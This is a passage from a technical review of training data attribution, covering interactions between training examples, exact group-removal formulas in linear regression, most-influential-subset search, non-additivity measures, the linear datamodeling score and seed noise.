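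For interchangeable copies, an experimenter can recover this detail by varying the number of copies and treating that number as the unit's state. Reference-free analysis already handles sites with many states, because a protein site can hold any of 20 amino acids. It defines a state's effect as the average outcome with that state minus the overall average. Suppose zero, one and two copies are equally common. The redundant pair has outcomes of 0, 1 and 1, so the three states have effects of −2/3, +1/3 and +1/3. A pair that works only together has outcomes of 0, 0 and 1, so the effects are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3. One unit with three states therefore distinguishes the two cases without an interaction term. This works only if it doesn't matter which copy is present, which may not be true of near-duplicates with different wording or errors.

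## Calculating joint effects exactly in linear regression

In linear regression, the effect of removing any group of training examples has an exact formula, which shows where interactions come from. Ordinary least squares (OLS) fits the parameters θ by minimising the sum of squared errors Σ (xᵢ·θ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ lists the features of example i and yᵢ is its label. Here the outcome is the model's prediction for a test point x*, and the reference is the full training set.

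A dataset of ten points is enough to show most of the effects. Eight inner points have the label 10, four at x = −1 and four at x = 1. Two outer points, at x = −4 and x = 4, have the label 0. The best-fitting line is flat at 8, so the model predicts 8 at the test point x = 0.5.

### Leverage and cross-leverage

Let K = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the training set. For squared error this is the Hessian, up to a constant factor. The leverage of example i is hᵢ = xᵢ·K⁻¹xᵢ, and the cross-leverage of examples i and j is hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·K⁻¹xⱼ. Raising the label of example j by 1 changes the prediction for example j by hⱼ and the prediction for example i by hᵢⱼ. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters d, so the average over n examples is d/n, and examples with unusual features have higher leverage.

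The line fitted to the ten-point dataset has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Each outer point has a leverage of 0.5 and each inner point 0.125. The cross-leverage of the two outer points is −0.3. It is negative because raising the right point's label lifts the right end of the line and lowers the left end. Raising the label of example i by 1 raises the test prediction by uᵢ = x*·K⁻¹xᵢ, which is 0.15 for the right outer point and 0.05 for the left one.

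### The exact removal formulas

Let rᵢ be the model's error on example i (prediction minus label), and let eᵢ be the error on the same example after refitting without the group S. Removing an example has the same effect as keeping it and changing its label to the refitted model's prediction, because an example with zero error exerts no pull on the fit. Removal therefore amounts to raising each label in the group by eᵢ, which gives

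change in test prediction = Σ uᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ = rᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼeⱼ.

The sums run over the removed examples, and hᵢᵢ is the leverage hᵢ. Both equations are exact. An influence function uses the old error rᵢ in place of the new error eᵢ. Unlike rᵢ, eᵢ depends on which other examples are removed, and this dependence is the source of every interaction in the model.

For a single example the second equation gives e = r/(1 − h), so the exact effect of removing example i is

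aᵢ = uᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The error at the right outer point is 8 before removal and 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 after. Removing the point raises the test prediction by 0.15 × 16 = 2.4. The influence estimate is 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, half the true effect, because the point had pulled the line towards itself and so reduced its own error.

For a pair there are two equations to solve. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, write the result as

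joint effect = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(aᵢ + aⱼ) + hᵢⱼ(uᵢrⱼ + uⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

If the cross-leverage is zero, the joint effect is aᵢ + aⱼ and the pair is exactly additive. Otherwise, the difference between the joint effect and aᵢ + aⱼ is the pair's interaction, where the "empty" set is the training data without i and j.

For a larger group, collect the leverages and cross-leverages of its members in a square matrix M, and write u and r for the lists of uᵢ and rᵢ. Then

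joint effect = u·(I − M)⁻¹r.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that keeps the old errors and replaces K with the same matrix computed from the remaining data. It also covers ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large parameters. With either formula, an analyst can calculate the effect of removing a group without refitting the model.

The inverse expands into a series,

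(I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + M³ + …

Influence functions keep only I. The term M adds the first round of knock-on effects, in which each removal changes the errors on the other removed examples. Later terms add further rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that stopping after k terms gives the k-th order Taylor approximation in the weight of the group. Second-order methods, such as that of Basu and colleagues, stop at I + M. Researchers also apply these methods to neural networks.

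### Amplification

Suppose the training set contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h. The cross-leverage between two copies is also h. All the copies have the same error after removal, so the equation becomes e = r + che, and e = r/(1 − ch). Removing all c copies therefore has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With c = 5 and h = 0.1 the ratio is 9, where an additive score would give 5. With h = 0.19 it is 81.

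The table gives the exact effect of removing some or all of five copies, in units of the influence estimate for one copy.

| Copies removed | Influence estimate | Exact effect, h = 0.1 | Exact effect, h = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.29 | 6.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.67 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

This is a milder form of the redundancy in the earlier two-document example, since each copy matters a little by itself and much more once the others are removed. Correcting for leverage barely helps, because five times the exact effect of one copy is only 5.6 for the group with h = 0.1 and 6.2 for the group with h = 0.19. A second-order approximation gives 7.5 for the first group, which is reasonable, but 9.75 for the second, about a tenth of the true effect.

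Hu and colleagues call this amplification and show that the ratio has no upper limit. Each copy's leverage must be below 1/c, and the ratio tends to infinity as the leverage approaches 1/c. At h = 0.19, the five copies supply 95% of the information about one direction in parameter space. After their removal, the remaining 5% determines the fit in that direction, so the effect is very large because the dataset contains little other evidence about it.

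### Cancellation and masking

The two outer points of the small dataset interact in the opposite way. Removing the right one raises the test prediction by 2.4, and removing the left one raises it by 0.8. Removing both leaves eight points on a flat line at height 10, which raises the prediction by only 2.0, less than removing the right point alone.

When only the right point is removed, the left point still pulls its end of the line down, which tilts the line up on the right and raises the test prediction above 10. Removing the left point as well makes the line flat again. In the pair formula, the cross term hᵢⱼ(uᵢrⱼ + uⱼrᵢ) is −0.3 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.15 × 8) = −0.48, which outweighs the amplifying effect of the smaller denominator. Hu and colleagues call it cancellation when a group has a smaller effect than one of its subsets.

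Statisticians met both effects when searching for outliers. Masking means that one outlier hides another, and swamping means that outliers make an ordinary point look like one. An amplified group is masked because each member has a small error while the others keep the fit close to it. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove an extreme case for a line through the origin in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. As two neighbouring points move far from the rest of the data, close to a line of slope 1, the sum of their exact single effects on the fitted slope tends to zero, since either point alone keeps the slope near 1. Removing both changes the slope to the value fitted to the remaining points.

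Cancellation resembles swamping. The left outer point appears to lower the test prediction, but after the right point is removed, removing the left one lowers the prediction by 0.4. Hu and colleagues point out that the comparison is not exact, because a classical outlier is unusual whatever the analyst wants to predict, whereas influence always refers to a particular outcome. Some of the classical remedies still apply. Huang and colleagues trace removing one point at a time and refitting to a 1980 textbook on regression diagnostics, and the use of cross-leverages to find influential groups to a 1984 paper.

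### When correcting for leverage is enough

If all the cross-leverages in a group are small, the sum of its exact single effects is close to the effect of removing the whole group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this approximation. It replaces each influence score with a better estimate of the effect of removing that one example, accounting for how the removal changes the curvature of the loss, and then sums the new scores. In linear regression, the new score is the exact single effect. In logistic regression, it is the influence score divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h now includes a factor p(1 − p) for the predicted probability p, so examples with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 have little leverage.

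The correction matters most when the model has many parameters relative to the number of training examples. With 2,000 independent examples and 1,000 random features, the average leverage is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, so plain influence functions underestimate the effects of single examples by about half. But random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a typical cross-leverage is about √1,000/2,000 = 0.016. For such data, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the rescaled sum should be accurate for groups much smaller than n/√d, which is about 63 examples here.

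They tested the method on five binary classification tasks with images, text and audio, using logistic regression and removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining in nearly every case, including for clusters of similar examples, while plain influence functions usually underestimated the effects. On the task of telling cats from dogs, plain influence functions also ranked the groups in the wrong order.

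These results help explain why Koh and colleagues found that influence estimates for groups are too small but rank the groups well. If all examples have similar leverage, plain influence functions underestimate every group's effect by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking fails when some groups have much more leverage than others. Exact duplicates are also a problem for the rescaled scores, because the theory requires small cross-leverages and two copies have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage. The clusters in the experiments were evidently not tight enough for this to matter much.

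### Searching for the most influential subset

Calculating a group's effect is less useful without a way to choose which group to examine. Most influential subset selection is the task of finding the k examples, or at most k, whose removal changes an outcome most in a chosen direction. Economists use it to check published conclusions. Huang and colleagues cite a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households produces a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Trying every group of 16 households at one second each would take over 10⁴⁶ years, so analysts rely on shortcuts.

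The shortcut that requires the least computation ranks examples by influence and takes the top k. A more accurate version ranks them by the exact effect of removing each one alone. Adaptive greedy selection removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates all the effects, and repeats until it has removed k examples.

A regression with one parameter and no intercept shows how the three can differ. The exact change in the coefficient on removing a group is

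Σ xᵢrᵢ / Σ xⱼ²,

where the upper sum runs over the removed examples and the lower sum over the remaining ones. Scale the data so that xᵢ² is the leverage of example i. Suppose there are two copies of example A, with xr = 1 and a leverage of 0.05, and two copies of example B, with xr = 0.7 and a leverage of 0.3. Many other examples have small effects in the opposite direction. The aim is to find the best pair.

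| Method | Pair removed | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by influence | A, A | 2.22 |
| Ranking by exact single effects | A, A | 2.22 |
| Adaptive greedy selection | A, B | 2.62 |
| Best possible | B, B | 3.50 |

The exact single effects are 1.05 for A and 1.00 for B, so both rankings put the two copies of A first. The adaptive method also starts by removing a copy of A. Removing B would then have a larger effect than removing the second copy of A, but the method cannot undo its first removal.

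Hu and colleagues prove that each of these failures can occur in linear regression. Ranking by influence can miss even the most influential example if leverages differ. Ranking by exact single effects always works if every cross-leverage is zero, but if even one is non-zero, the ranking fails for some choice of labels and test point. These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often the failures occur.

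Their guarantee for the adaptive method covers pairs. In a setting where two mislabelled examples cancel, the method finds the best pair if that pair includes the most influential single example. This does not depend on the details of the setting, because refitting after the first removal gives the exact effect of every possible second removal, so the second choice is the best available given the first. In the ten-point dataset, the adaptive method removes the right outer point and then one of the inner points at x = 1, for a total effect of 2.66. Ranking by exact single effects removes both outer points, for a total effect of only 2.0.

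The condition fails for clusters of copies, as it did with A and B, because the best group does not include the most influential single example. There is also no general guarantee that the greedy result will be nearly as good as the best one. The standard guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each example adds less as the group grows. With amplification, each example adds more as the group grows, and Hu and colleagues show that even the second-order approximation generally lacks diminishing returns.

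### Results on real data

Hu and colleagues compared adaptive selection with one-pass ranking on three datasets, using 50 test points for each. The first dataset, Concrete, contains 1,030 samples of concrete and their strengths. The model was a linear regression, so the one-pass method could rank examples by their exact single effects. The other two datasets were classification tasks, for which the one-pass method ranked examples by influence and the outcome was the log-odds of the correct label. One was Waveform, with a logistic regression on 3,254 examples from two classes, and the other was MNIST, with a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits.

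The adaptive method found groups with larger actual effects on average, and won on more test points, for all three datasets and every group size tested. For the neural network, the random seed changed only the size of this advantage. The advantage therefore extends beyond linear models, but the comparison doesn't measure how close either method came to the best possible group.

This method can require a lot of computation. The regression experiments ran in under 20 seconds, but the MNIST evaluation took about 28 hours for groups of up to 50 examples, even though Hu and colleagues removed five examples at a time and continued training from the previous model instead of starting from scratch. Refitting after each removal is infeasible for a large language model.

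Huang and colleagues tested methods on an easier task, which was to find any group of at most about 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. In one simulation, 1,000 points follow a downward trend, but ten points far to the right give the full dataset an upward slope of 0.52. Removing those ten changes the slope to −0.99. The adaptive method removes exactly the ten distant points, while both one-pass rankings choose a mixture of distant and ordinary points whose removal doesn't change the sign.

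In real data too, removing a small group of points can reverse a result. Removing 172 of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells reverses the sign of the association between two genes, and removing three of 340 house sales changes the estimated effect of pool area on price from positive to slightly negative. Both rankings missed these groups, and the adaptive method found them. It was the only type of method that passed all the tests with real data, and the version that uses exact single effects also passed every simulation. On 75,000 simulated points with 50 features, ranking by influence took 0.03 seconds and the exact adaptive method took 76 seconds. The failures involved points with extreme leverage, which would have been visible in a simple plot of these small regressions but might not be in a model with thousands of features.

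### An exact search for one coefficient

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows how to find the best group for a single regression coefficient without trying every combination. The method starts from the ratio Σ xᵢrᵢ / Σ xⱼ², whose numerator and denominator are additive although the ratio itself is not. A group's effect exceeds a number η exactly when its numerator minus η times its denominator is positive. That difference equals the sum of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² over the group, minus a constant. For any fixed η, the best group therefore consists of the k examples with the highest values of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ².

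The algorithm starts with η = 0, picks the k highest-scoring examples, sets η to the effect of removing them, and repeats until the group stops changing. In the example with A and B, the first round scores A at 1 and B at 0.7, so it selects both copies of A, whose removal has an effect of 2.22. With η = 2.22, the scores are 1.11 for A and 1.37 for B, so the second round selects both copies of B. With η = 3.5, the selection stays the same, so the search ends at the best pair.

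Each round uses an ordinary additive score, but the scores change with the size of the effect already found and give more weight to leverage as η rises. The method matched exhaustive search in every simulation small enough to check. It took less than 0.2 seconds for a million examples and groups of 100,000, and needed at most six rounds in the main speed tests.

Konrad and Kuschnig used the exact answers to measure how well the adaptive method does in practice. Across seven trials of small loans, it often came close to the maximum effect but chose a different group of households from the one that produces it. In a trial in Mongolia, an early wrong choice kept it well below the maximum over a wide range of group sizes. Huang and colleagues had found no realistic failures of the exact adaptive method, but the findings are compatible because they counted it a success if the sign changed. Researchers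 can probably rely on the adaptive method to judge how fragile a result is, but they should be more careful when using it to identify which examples are responsible.

The exact search handles only one coefficient, after the analyst has removed the influence of all other features from the data, and it keeps that adjustment fixed as it drops examples. Predictions that depend on several refitted parameters at once, and nonlinear models in general, don't reduce to a ratio of this kind.

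### Whether a large effect is unusual

Any search for the worst group will find one with some effect, even in unremarkable data. Konrad and Kuschnig propose a test for linear regression that compares the largest effect found with what chance would produce. They set aside the suspect group, divide the remaining data into blocks, find the most influential group in each block, and fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes maxima, to those groups' effects. The test is useful if the conclusion is meant to hold for new samples. It matters less to a company that wants to know how removing a certain archive would change an existing model, because that effect is real even if it is not unusual.

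*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves that linear regression is stable when the number of removed examples is a small fraction of the data, even if an adversary chooses them. The proof requires independent examples, very few extreme values (no heavy tails), and features that are not almost redundant. Two well-known economic datasets that had seemed fragile violate these conditions. In one, many of the influential examples have outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean. In the other, they come from a few countries and years and are strongly correlated.

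Azar and colleagues then refitted both datasets with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does. Reversing the conclusions then required removing two to six times as many examples from the first dataset and over 50% more from the second. Changing the loss thus helped more with extreme values than with correlated examples. Web text collections contain many near-duplicate documents, so independence is the condition they are most likely to violate.

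## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour is non-additive

A thousand training units form 499,500 pairs, so it makes sense to measure how much an additive account gets wrong before searching for the pairs responsible. One test is to train models on random subsets of the data, with at least two random seeds per subset, and estimate how much of the variation between subsets the best additive model could explain after subtracting the seed noise. A second is to remove a few groups that matter for the decision at hand, such as one publisher's archive, retrain, and compare the actual effects with the summed attribution scores. Both tests are necessary because an additive model can fit random subsets almost perfectly and still fail on a particular group.

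### The error of the best additive model

Saunshi and colleagues prove that the error of the best linear datamodel comes entirely from interactions. Suppose each random subset includes every unit independently with probability p, and write the outcome in the Fourier expansion for that p. Let B₀ be the square of the constant term, B₁ the sum of the squared coefficients of all single units, B₂ the sum for all pairs, and so on. Then

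smallest mean squared error of any additive model = B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + …

The proof uses the fact that the terms of the expansion are uncorrelated over the random subsets and each have a mean square of 1. The mean squared error of any approximation is therefore the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and the true ones. An additive model can match the constant and the single-unit coefficients exactly, but it has no terms for larger sets, so their squared coefficients remain as error. The theorem requires no assumptions about the network or the training algorithm.

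The outcome's variance across subsets is B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …, and additive terms explain B₁/(B₁ + B₂ + …) of it. For the redundant pair at p = 0.5, the expansion was 3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4. This gives B₀ = 9/16, B₁ = 1/8 and B₂ = 1/16, so additive terms explain two thirds of the variance.

### Estimating the error without fitting the model

The obvious way to find the error is to fit a linear datamodel and test it on new subsets, but the number of training runs this takes can grow in proportion to the number of units. Saunshi and colleagues avoid the fit by comparing models trained on overlapping subsets. They draw a random subset x and make a partner x′ by keeping each unit's status (present or absent) with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The noise stability h(ρ) is the average product of the two outcomes. A single unit's status has correlation ρ between the two subsets, so a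 term with k units has correlation ρᵏ, and

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train models on many pairs of subsets at a few small values of ρ, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and average the products of their outcomes.
2. Fit a quadratic in ρ with no negative coefficients to these averages. Its constant estimates B₀ and its linear coefficient estimates B₁.
3. Average the squared outcome, which is h(1), the sum of all the B's.
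4. Subtract the estimates of B₀ and B₁ from h(1). What remains is the error of the best additive model.

For the redundant pair, h(0) = 0.5625, h(0.1) = 0.5756, h(0.2) = 0.59 and h(1) = 0.75. Fitting the quadratic recovers B₀ = 0.5625 and B₁ = 0.125. Subtracting both from h(1) gives the correct error, 0.0625.

For an outcome with a bounded range, estimating the true error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ runs, regardless of the number of units. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as many runs, so the method is better for rough estimates than precise ones. In step 3, if the result of a single run is squared, seed noise inflates h(1) and looks like interaction. Multiplying the results of two independent runs on the same subset avoids this.

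Saunshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the margin as the outcome. They drew random halves of a pool of 10,000 training images and trained 12,000 networks at each of three values of ρ. At about 30 seconds per network, this is around 300 hours of training. The normalised residual, which is the additive model's error divided by the mean squared margin, was less than 0.1 for almost half of the test images. The estimates depended somewhat on the chosen values of ρ. Estimates from two different choices had a rank correlation of about 0.8.

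These results are less favourable to additivity than they look, because the residual is divided by the mean squared margin, which includes the square of the average margin. A constant outcome would have a normalised residual of zero, even though it has no variation for an additive model to explain. The redundant pair at p = 0.5 has a normalised residual of 0.0625/0.75 = 0.083, below the 0.1 threshold, but additive terms leave a third of its variance unexplained. The denominator is also small for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero, which may partly explain why the fit was worst there. Dividing by h(1) − B₀ instead gives the share of variance that additive terms don't explain, and requires no further training.

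### Why a good linear fit can hide interactions

The share of variance that additive terms explain depends on how often the units are present, even if the interaction never changes. If each unit is present with probability p, the share is 2p/(1 + p) for a complementary pair and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) for a redundant pair.

| Probability of including each unit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive share, complementary pair | 18% | 67% | 95% |
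| Additive share, redundant pair | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| Mean squared error of the best additive model, either pair | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |

At p = 0.9, exactly one unit is missing from 18% of subsets and both from 1%. The complementary pair fails in all of these subsets, and an additive model describes the common case of one missing unit well. The redundant pair fails only when both are missing, so nearly all of its small variance is a joint effect.

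Even with a share of 95%, an additive model can be seriously wrong about the effect of removing units together. The best additive model of the complementary pair at p = 0.9 predicts an outcome of 0.99 with both units, 0.09 with one and −0.81 with neither. The actual outcomes are 1, 0 and 0. The model predicts that removing both units will lower the outcome by 1.8, but it actually falls by 1. This mistake adds little to the average error because few subsets lack both units.

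An additive model can also fit well despite a strong interaction if there are many other effects. Suppose 1,000 units each change the outcome by 0.1, and one pair of them has an interaction of 1. At p = 0.5, the single effects contribute a variance of 2.5 and the pair contributes 0.0625, so an additive model explains nearly 98% of the variance while missing an interaction ten times as large as any single effect. Conversely, if every pair had an interaction of only 0.01, the pairs together would contribute a variance of 3.1, more than the single effects. A poor additive fit may therefore come from many weak interactions, and a search for a few strong ones would then find nothing.

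Geneticists have long faced the same puzzle. Genes work together in cells, yet additive effects account for most of the genetic variation in traits. Hill, Goddard and Visscher reviewed the evidence in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008) and found that the additive part was typically more than half of the genetic variance and often close to all of it. Their explanation is that many variants are rare, and combinations of rare variants are rarer still. For example, suppose a trait is the sum of one complementary pair and one redundant pair. Neither pair is additive, but at p = 0.9 additive terms explain 90% of the trait's variance, because the redundant pair varies too little to contribute much.

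Later estimates from human data agree, but they also show that non-additive effects are hard to measure. In 2021 Hivert and colleagues analysed 70 traits in about 255,000 unrelated people. Additive effects of common variants explained 21% of the variation in a trait on average. The estimate for interactions between pairs of variants was 5.5%, which was not significantly different from zero, and they concluded that a precise estimate would take many millions of people. A small or uncertain interaction variance is therefore weak evidence about how genes work. The same is true of training data, because when a small part of a corpus is removed at random, any given document is rarely absent, and additive terms dominate under that condition.

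### Evidence that summed scores predict well

In 2019, Koh and colleagues provided the first substantial evidence that sums of influence scores could be useful for large groups of training examples. For groups they constructed, the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were high, although the predictions had large errors in the size of the effects. They also tested groups that arise naturally. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, where each group was the set of examples labelled by one automatic rule, the rank correlation was 1. For groups of sentences written by individual crowdworkers, it was between 0.77 and 0.86.

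All of these models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty keeps influence functions from underestimating the effect of removing copies of one example by more than a factor of roughly 1 + σ/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and σ is the largest curvature of the loss. In the experiments this limit was too loose to explain the high correlations, and Koh and colleagues constructed data for which the influence estimate and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. Real datasets evidently have some property that keeps the correlations high, but the theory does not identify it.

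*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported comparable results for neural networks. Its method differentiates the outcome through every step of training, which gives the exact first-order effect of each example's weight for one training run. Earlier methods approximated this effect. Ilyas and Engstrom assessed the method by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. To calculate an LDS, an evaluator retrains the model on many random subsets of one fixed size and adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outcomes, usually averaged over many test examples.

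When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's estimates became less accurate as the fraction removed rose towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to curvature, which a first-order estimate does not include.

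So additive scores can be nearly exact when little of the training set is removed. But the examples were removed at random, and removing a random 1% deletes both members of a given pair in only about one in 10,000 subsets. The evaluation could therefore hardly detect that two documents were duplicates. It is also weak evidence about the effect of removing a publisher's archive that makes up 1% of the corpus, because the documents in an archive are likely to be related.

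*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) later applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over the full run of about 30,000 steps, 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradients kept the scores finite, but the LDS was then only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds, each measured on 12 subsets. In windows of 100 steps, the larger model's LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. The failure over the full run may be mostly numerical, so it isn't clear evidence of interaction between training examples.

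The same experiments show why it is worth removing whole groups. The scores for worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero, though many examples were strongly helpful and many were strongly harmful. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes over the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. This is not a clean test of additivity, because the scores describe the loss over 100 steps and the deletion lasted much longer. But it shows that a model can need a group of examples even when their scores cancel out in a sum.

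If there are few enough units, an experimenter can measure the non-additive share directly. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) divided arithmetic training data into eight groups by the number of operations in each problem, then trained models on all 256 subsets with three seeds each. Interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance in accuracy during training and about 22% at the end. Two halves of the data with the longest problems were complementary around the time the model learned the task but redundant by the end, with an average interaction of −0.20.

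This is far from the near-perfect fit that Ilyas and colleagues found for linear datamodels of CIFAR-10. The two studies differ in ways that probably matter. Training on subsets of eight large groups leaves out a whole kind of problem much more often than training on random halves of 50,000 images does, and accuracy is bounded, unlike margins. A good additive fit in one setting is therefore little reason to expect one in another.

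### What the linear datamodeling score measures

A common objection to the LDS is that it favours additive methods. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the score is based on treating a subset's attribution as the sum of its members' attributions. A method that models interactions has to discard the interactions and supply one number per unit before an evaluator can calculate its LDS.

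Heidari and colleagues illustrate the loss with four training groups. The model succeeds only if its training set contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values of any two groups sum to 1/2. The model succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with two, but the sums are all equal, so the rank correlation is undefined. A model of the joint effects would predict all six outcomes correctly, but the rank correlation would not reflect its accuracy.

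Experiments showed a similar loss. On a reasoning task with eight groups, one nonlinear datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcomes. Reducing the same datamodel to Shapley values and summing them lowered the correlation to 0.39, close to a linear datamodel's 0.34. An evaluator can avoid this loss by calculating the rank correlation from direct predictions, which works for both additive and non-additive methods.

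Despite the objection, a high LDS is evidence that sums of scores can rank random subsets of the size tested. The outcomes come from actual retraining, so if interactions dominate, no set of scores will have a high LDS. A high LDS doesn't show that the sums can rank other kinds of groups or predict the size of an effect. Every subset has the same number of examples, so adding a constant to every score leaves the LDS unchanged, but it adds 10,000 times that constant to the predicted effect of an archive with 10,000 documents.

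A low LDS is harder to interpret because the scores may be inaccurate, the outcome may be non-additive, or random seeds may make the retrained models differ.

### Noise between training runs

Seed noise lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the noise-to-signal ratio λ as the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets in the average outcome. If an evaluator averages R runs per subset, noise multiplies the correlation by

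1/√(1 + λ/R).

This formula is exact for ordinary (Pearson) correlation and close for rank correlation in their data. The table shows the highest correlation that perfect predictions could reach, calculated from their median noise ratios for an image classifier and two fine-tuned language models.

| Task | λ | Ceiling with 1 run per subset | Ceiling with 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (image classification) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
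| QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (predicting text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.45 could therefore be nearly perfect on one task and mediocre on another. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. The variance between runs on the same subset estimates the noise, and averaging R runs leaves 1/R of that variance. By subtracting it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a bias in rank correlations based on few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

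The same subtraction is essential when estimating the non-additive share of variance. If the average outcome is perfectly additive and λ = 3.43, then with one run per subset the best additive model explains only 1/4.43 = 23% of the observed variance. Someone who ignored the noise would wrongly attribute the other 77% to interactions.

Noise is a bigger obstacle still for individual interactions. With m runs of standard deviation s under each of the four conditions (neither unit, either one alone, and both), the estimate has standard error

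2s/√m.

With s = 0.2, m must be 3,600 runs per condition, or 14,400 runs in all, for an interaction of 0.02 to equal three standard errors. If the true interaction is exactly 0.02, the estimate still has only a 50% chance of exceeding that threshold. An interaction of 0.2 needs 36 runs per condition to equal three standard errors. Direct retraining is therefore practical for strong interactions but impractical for weak ones unless the experimenter can reduce the noise.

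Using the same seeds in all four conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. Any effect of a seed that is the same in every condition then cancels out of the interaction, as does any change the seed makes to the separate effect of either unit. Only the variation between seeds in the interaction itself remains. If this has a standard deviation of 0.05, then 57 seeds are enough to detect an interaction of 0.02 at three standard errors, which takes 228 runs instead of 14,400. The saving depends on runs with the same seed staying similar after a small change to the data, and there is no saving if they diverge completely.

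Ilyas and Engstrom make training fully deterministic by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs on the same data then produce the same model, and four runs give the exact interaction for that seed. The result shows how one particular model would have turned out with different training data, rather than how the learning algorithm behaves on average. This suits someone investigating a deployed model, but it is less useful to someone choosing data for a future model, who can't assume that the result will carry over. Lee and colleagues found that the rankings of individual training blocks were almost unrelated across seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, with rank correlations of at most 0.09, although patterns for whole families of data did recur.

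An exact result for one seed can also be uninformative. If training is so sensitive that deleting any document in effect redraws the outcome at random, the interaction measured for a single seed has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, twenty times the effect in the example. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict MAGIC to smooth training procedures, in which a small change to an example's weight has a predictable effect. Standard procedures often have to be modified to meet this condition. It can be enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then doesn't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

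The alternative is to treat the variation between seeds as part of what the data determine. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) introduced distributional attribution, which treats the outcome of training on a dataset as a distribution over models. An example's influence can be its effect on the average outcome, on the variance, or on the whole distribution. On this view, the LDS tests only predictions of the average. A poor match between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining also need not mean that the scores are wrong, because removing one example shifts the distribution so slightly that it takes many runs to detect the change.

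Averages can miss effects that matter. If the log-odds of a correct answer are 4 in every run, and adding a document changes them to 10 in half the runs and −2 in the other half, the average is still 4. The document has no influence on the average, but it makes the model wrong nearly half the time. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version in a small regression problem, where the example with the most influence on the distribution barely changed the average prediction but greatly reduced its uncertainty.

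The same four conditions can reveal interactions in the spread of outcomes if we compare the variance between seeds instead of the average. For instance, a model's answers might be consistent across seeds when trained with either of two documents, but vary when trained with both. Measuring this takes many runs per condition because variance is hard to estimate from a few. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reduce retraining by estimating how the parameters of each model in a trained set would shift without a given example. However, these estimates are first-order, so the estimated shift for a group of examples is the sum of their individual shifts, as with ordinary influence scores.

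## Screening for interacting examples with methods from genetics

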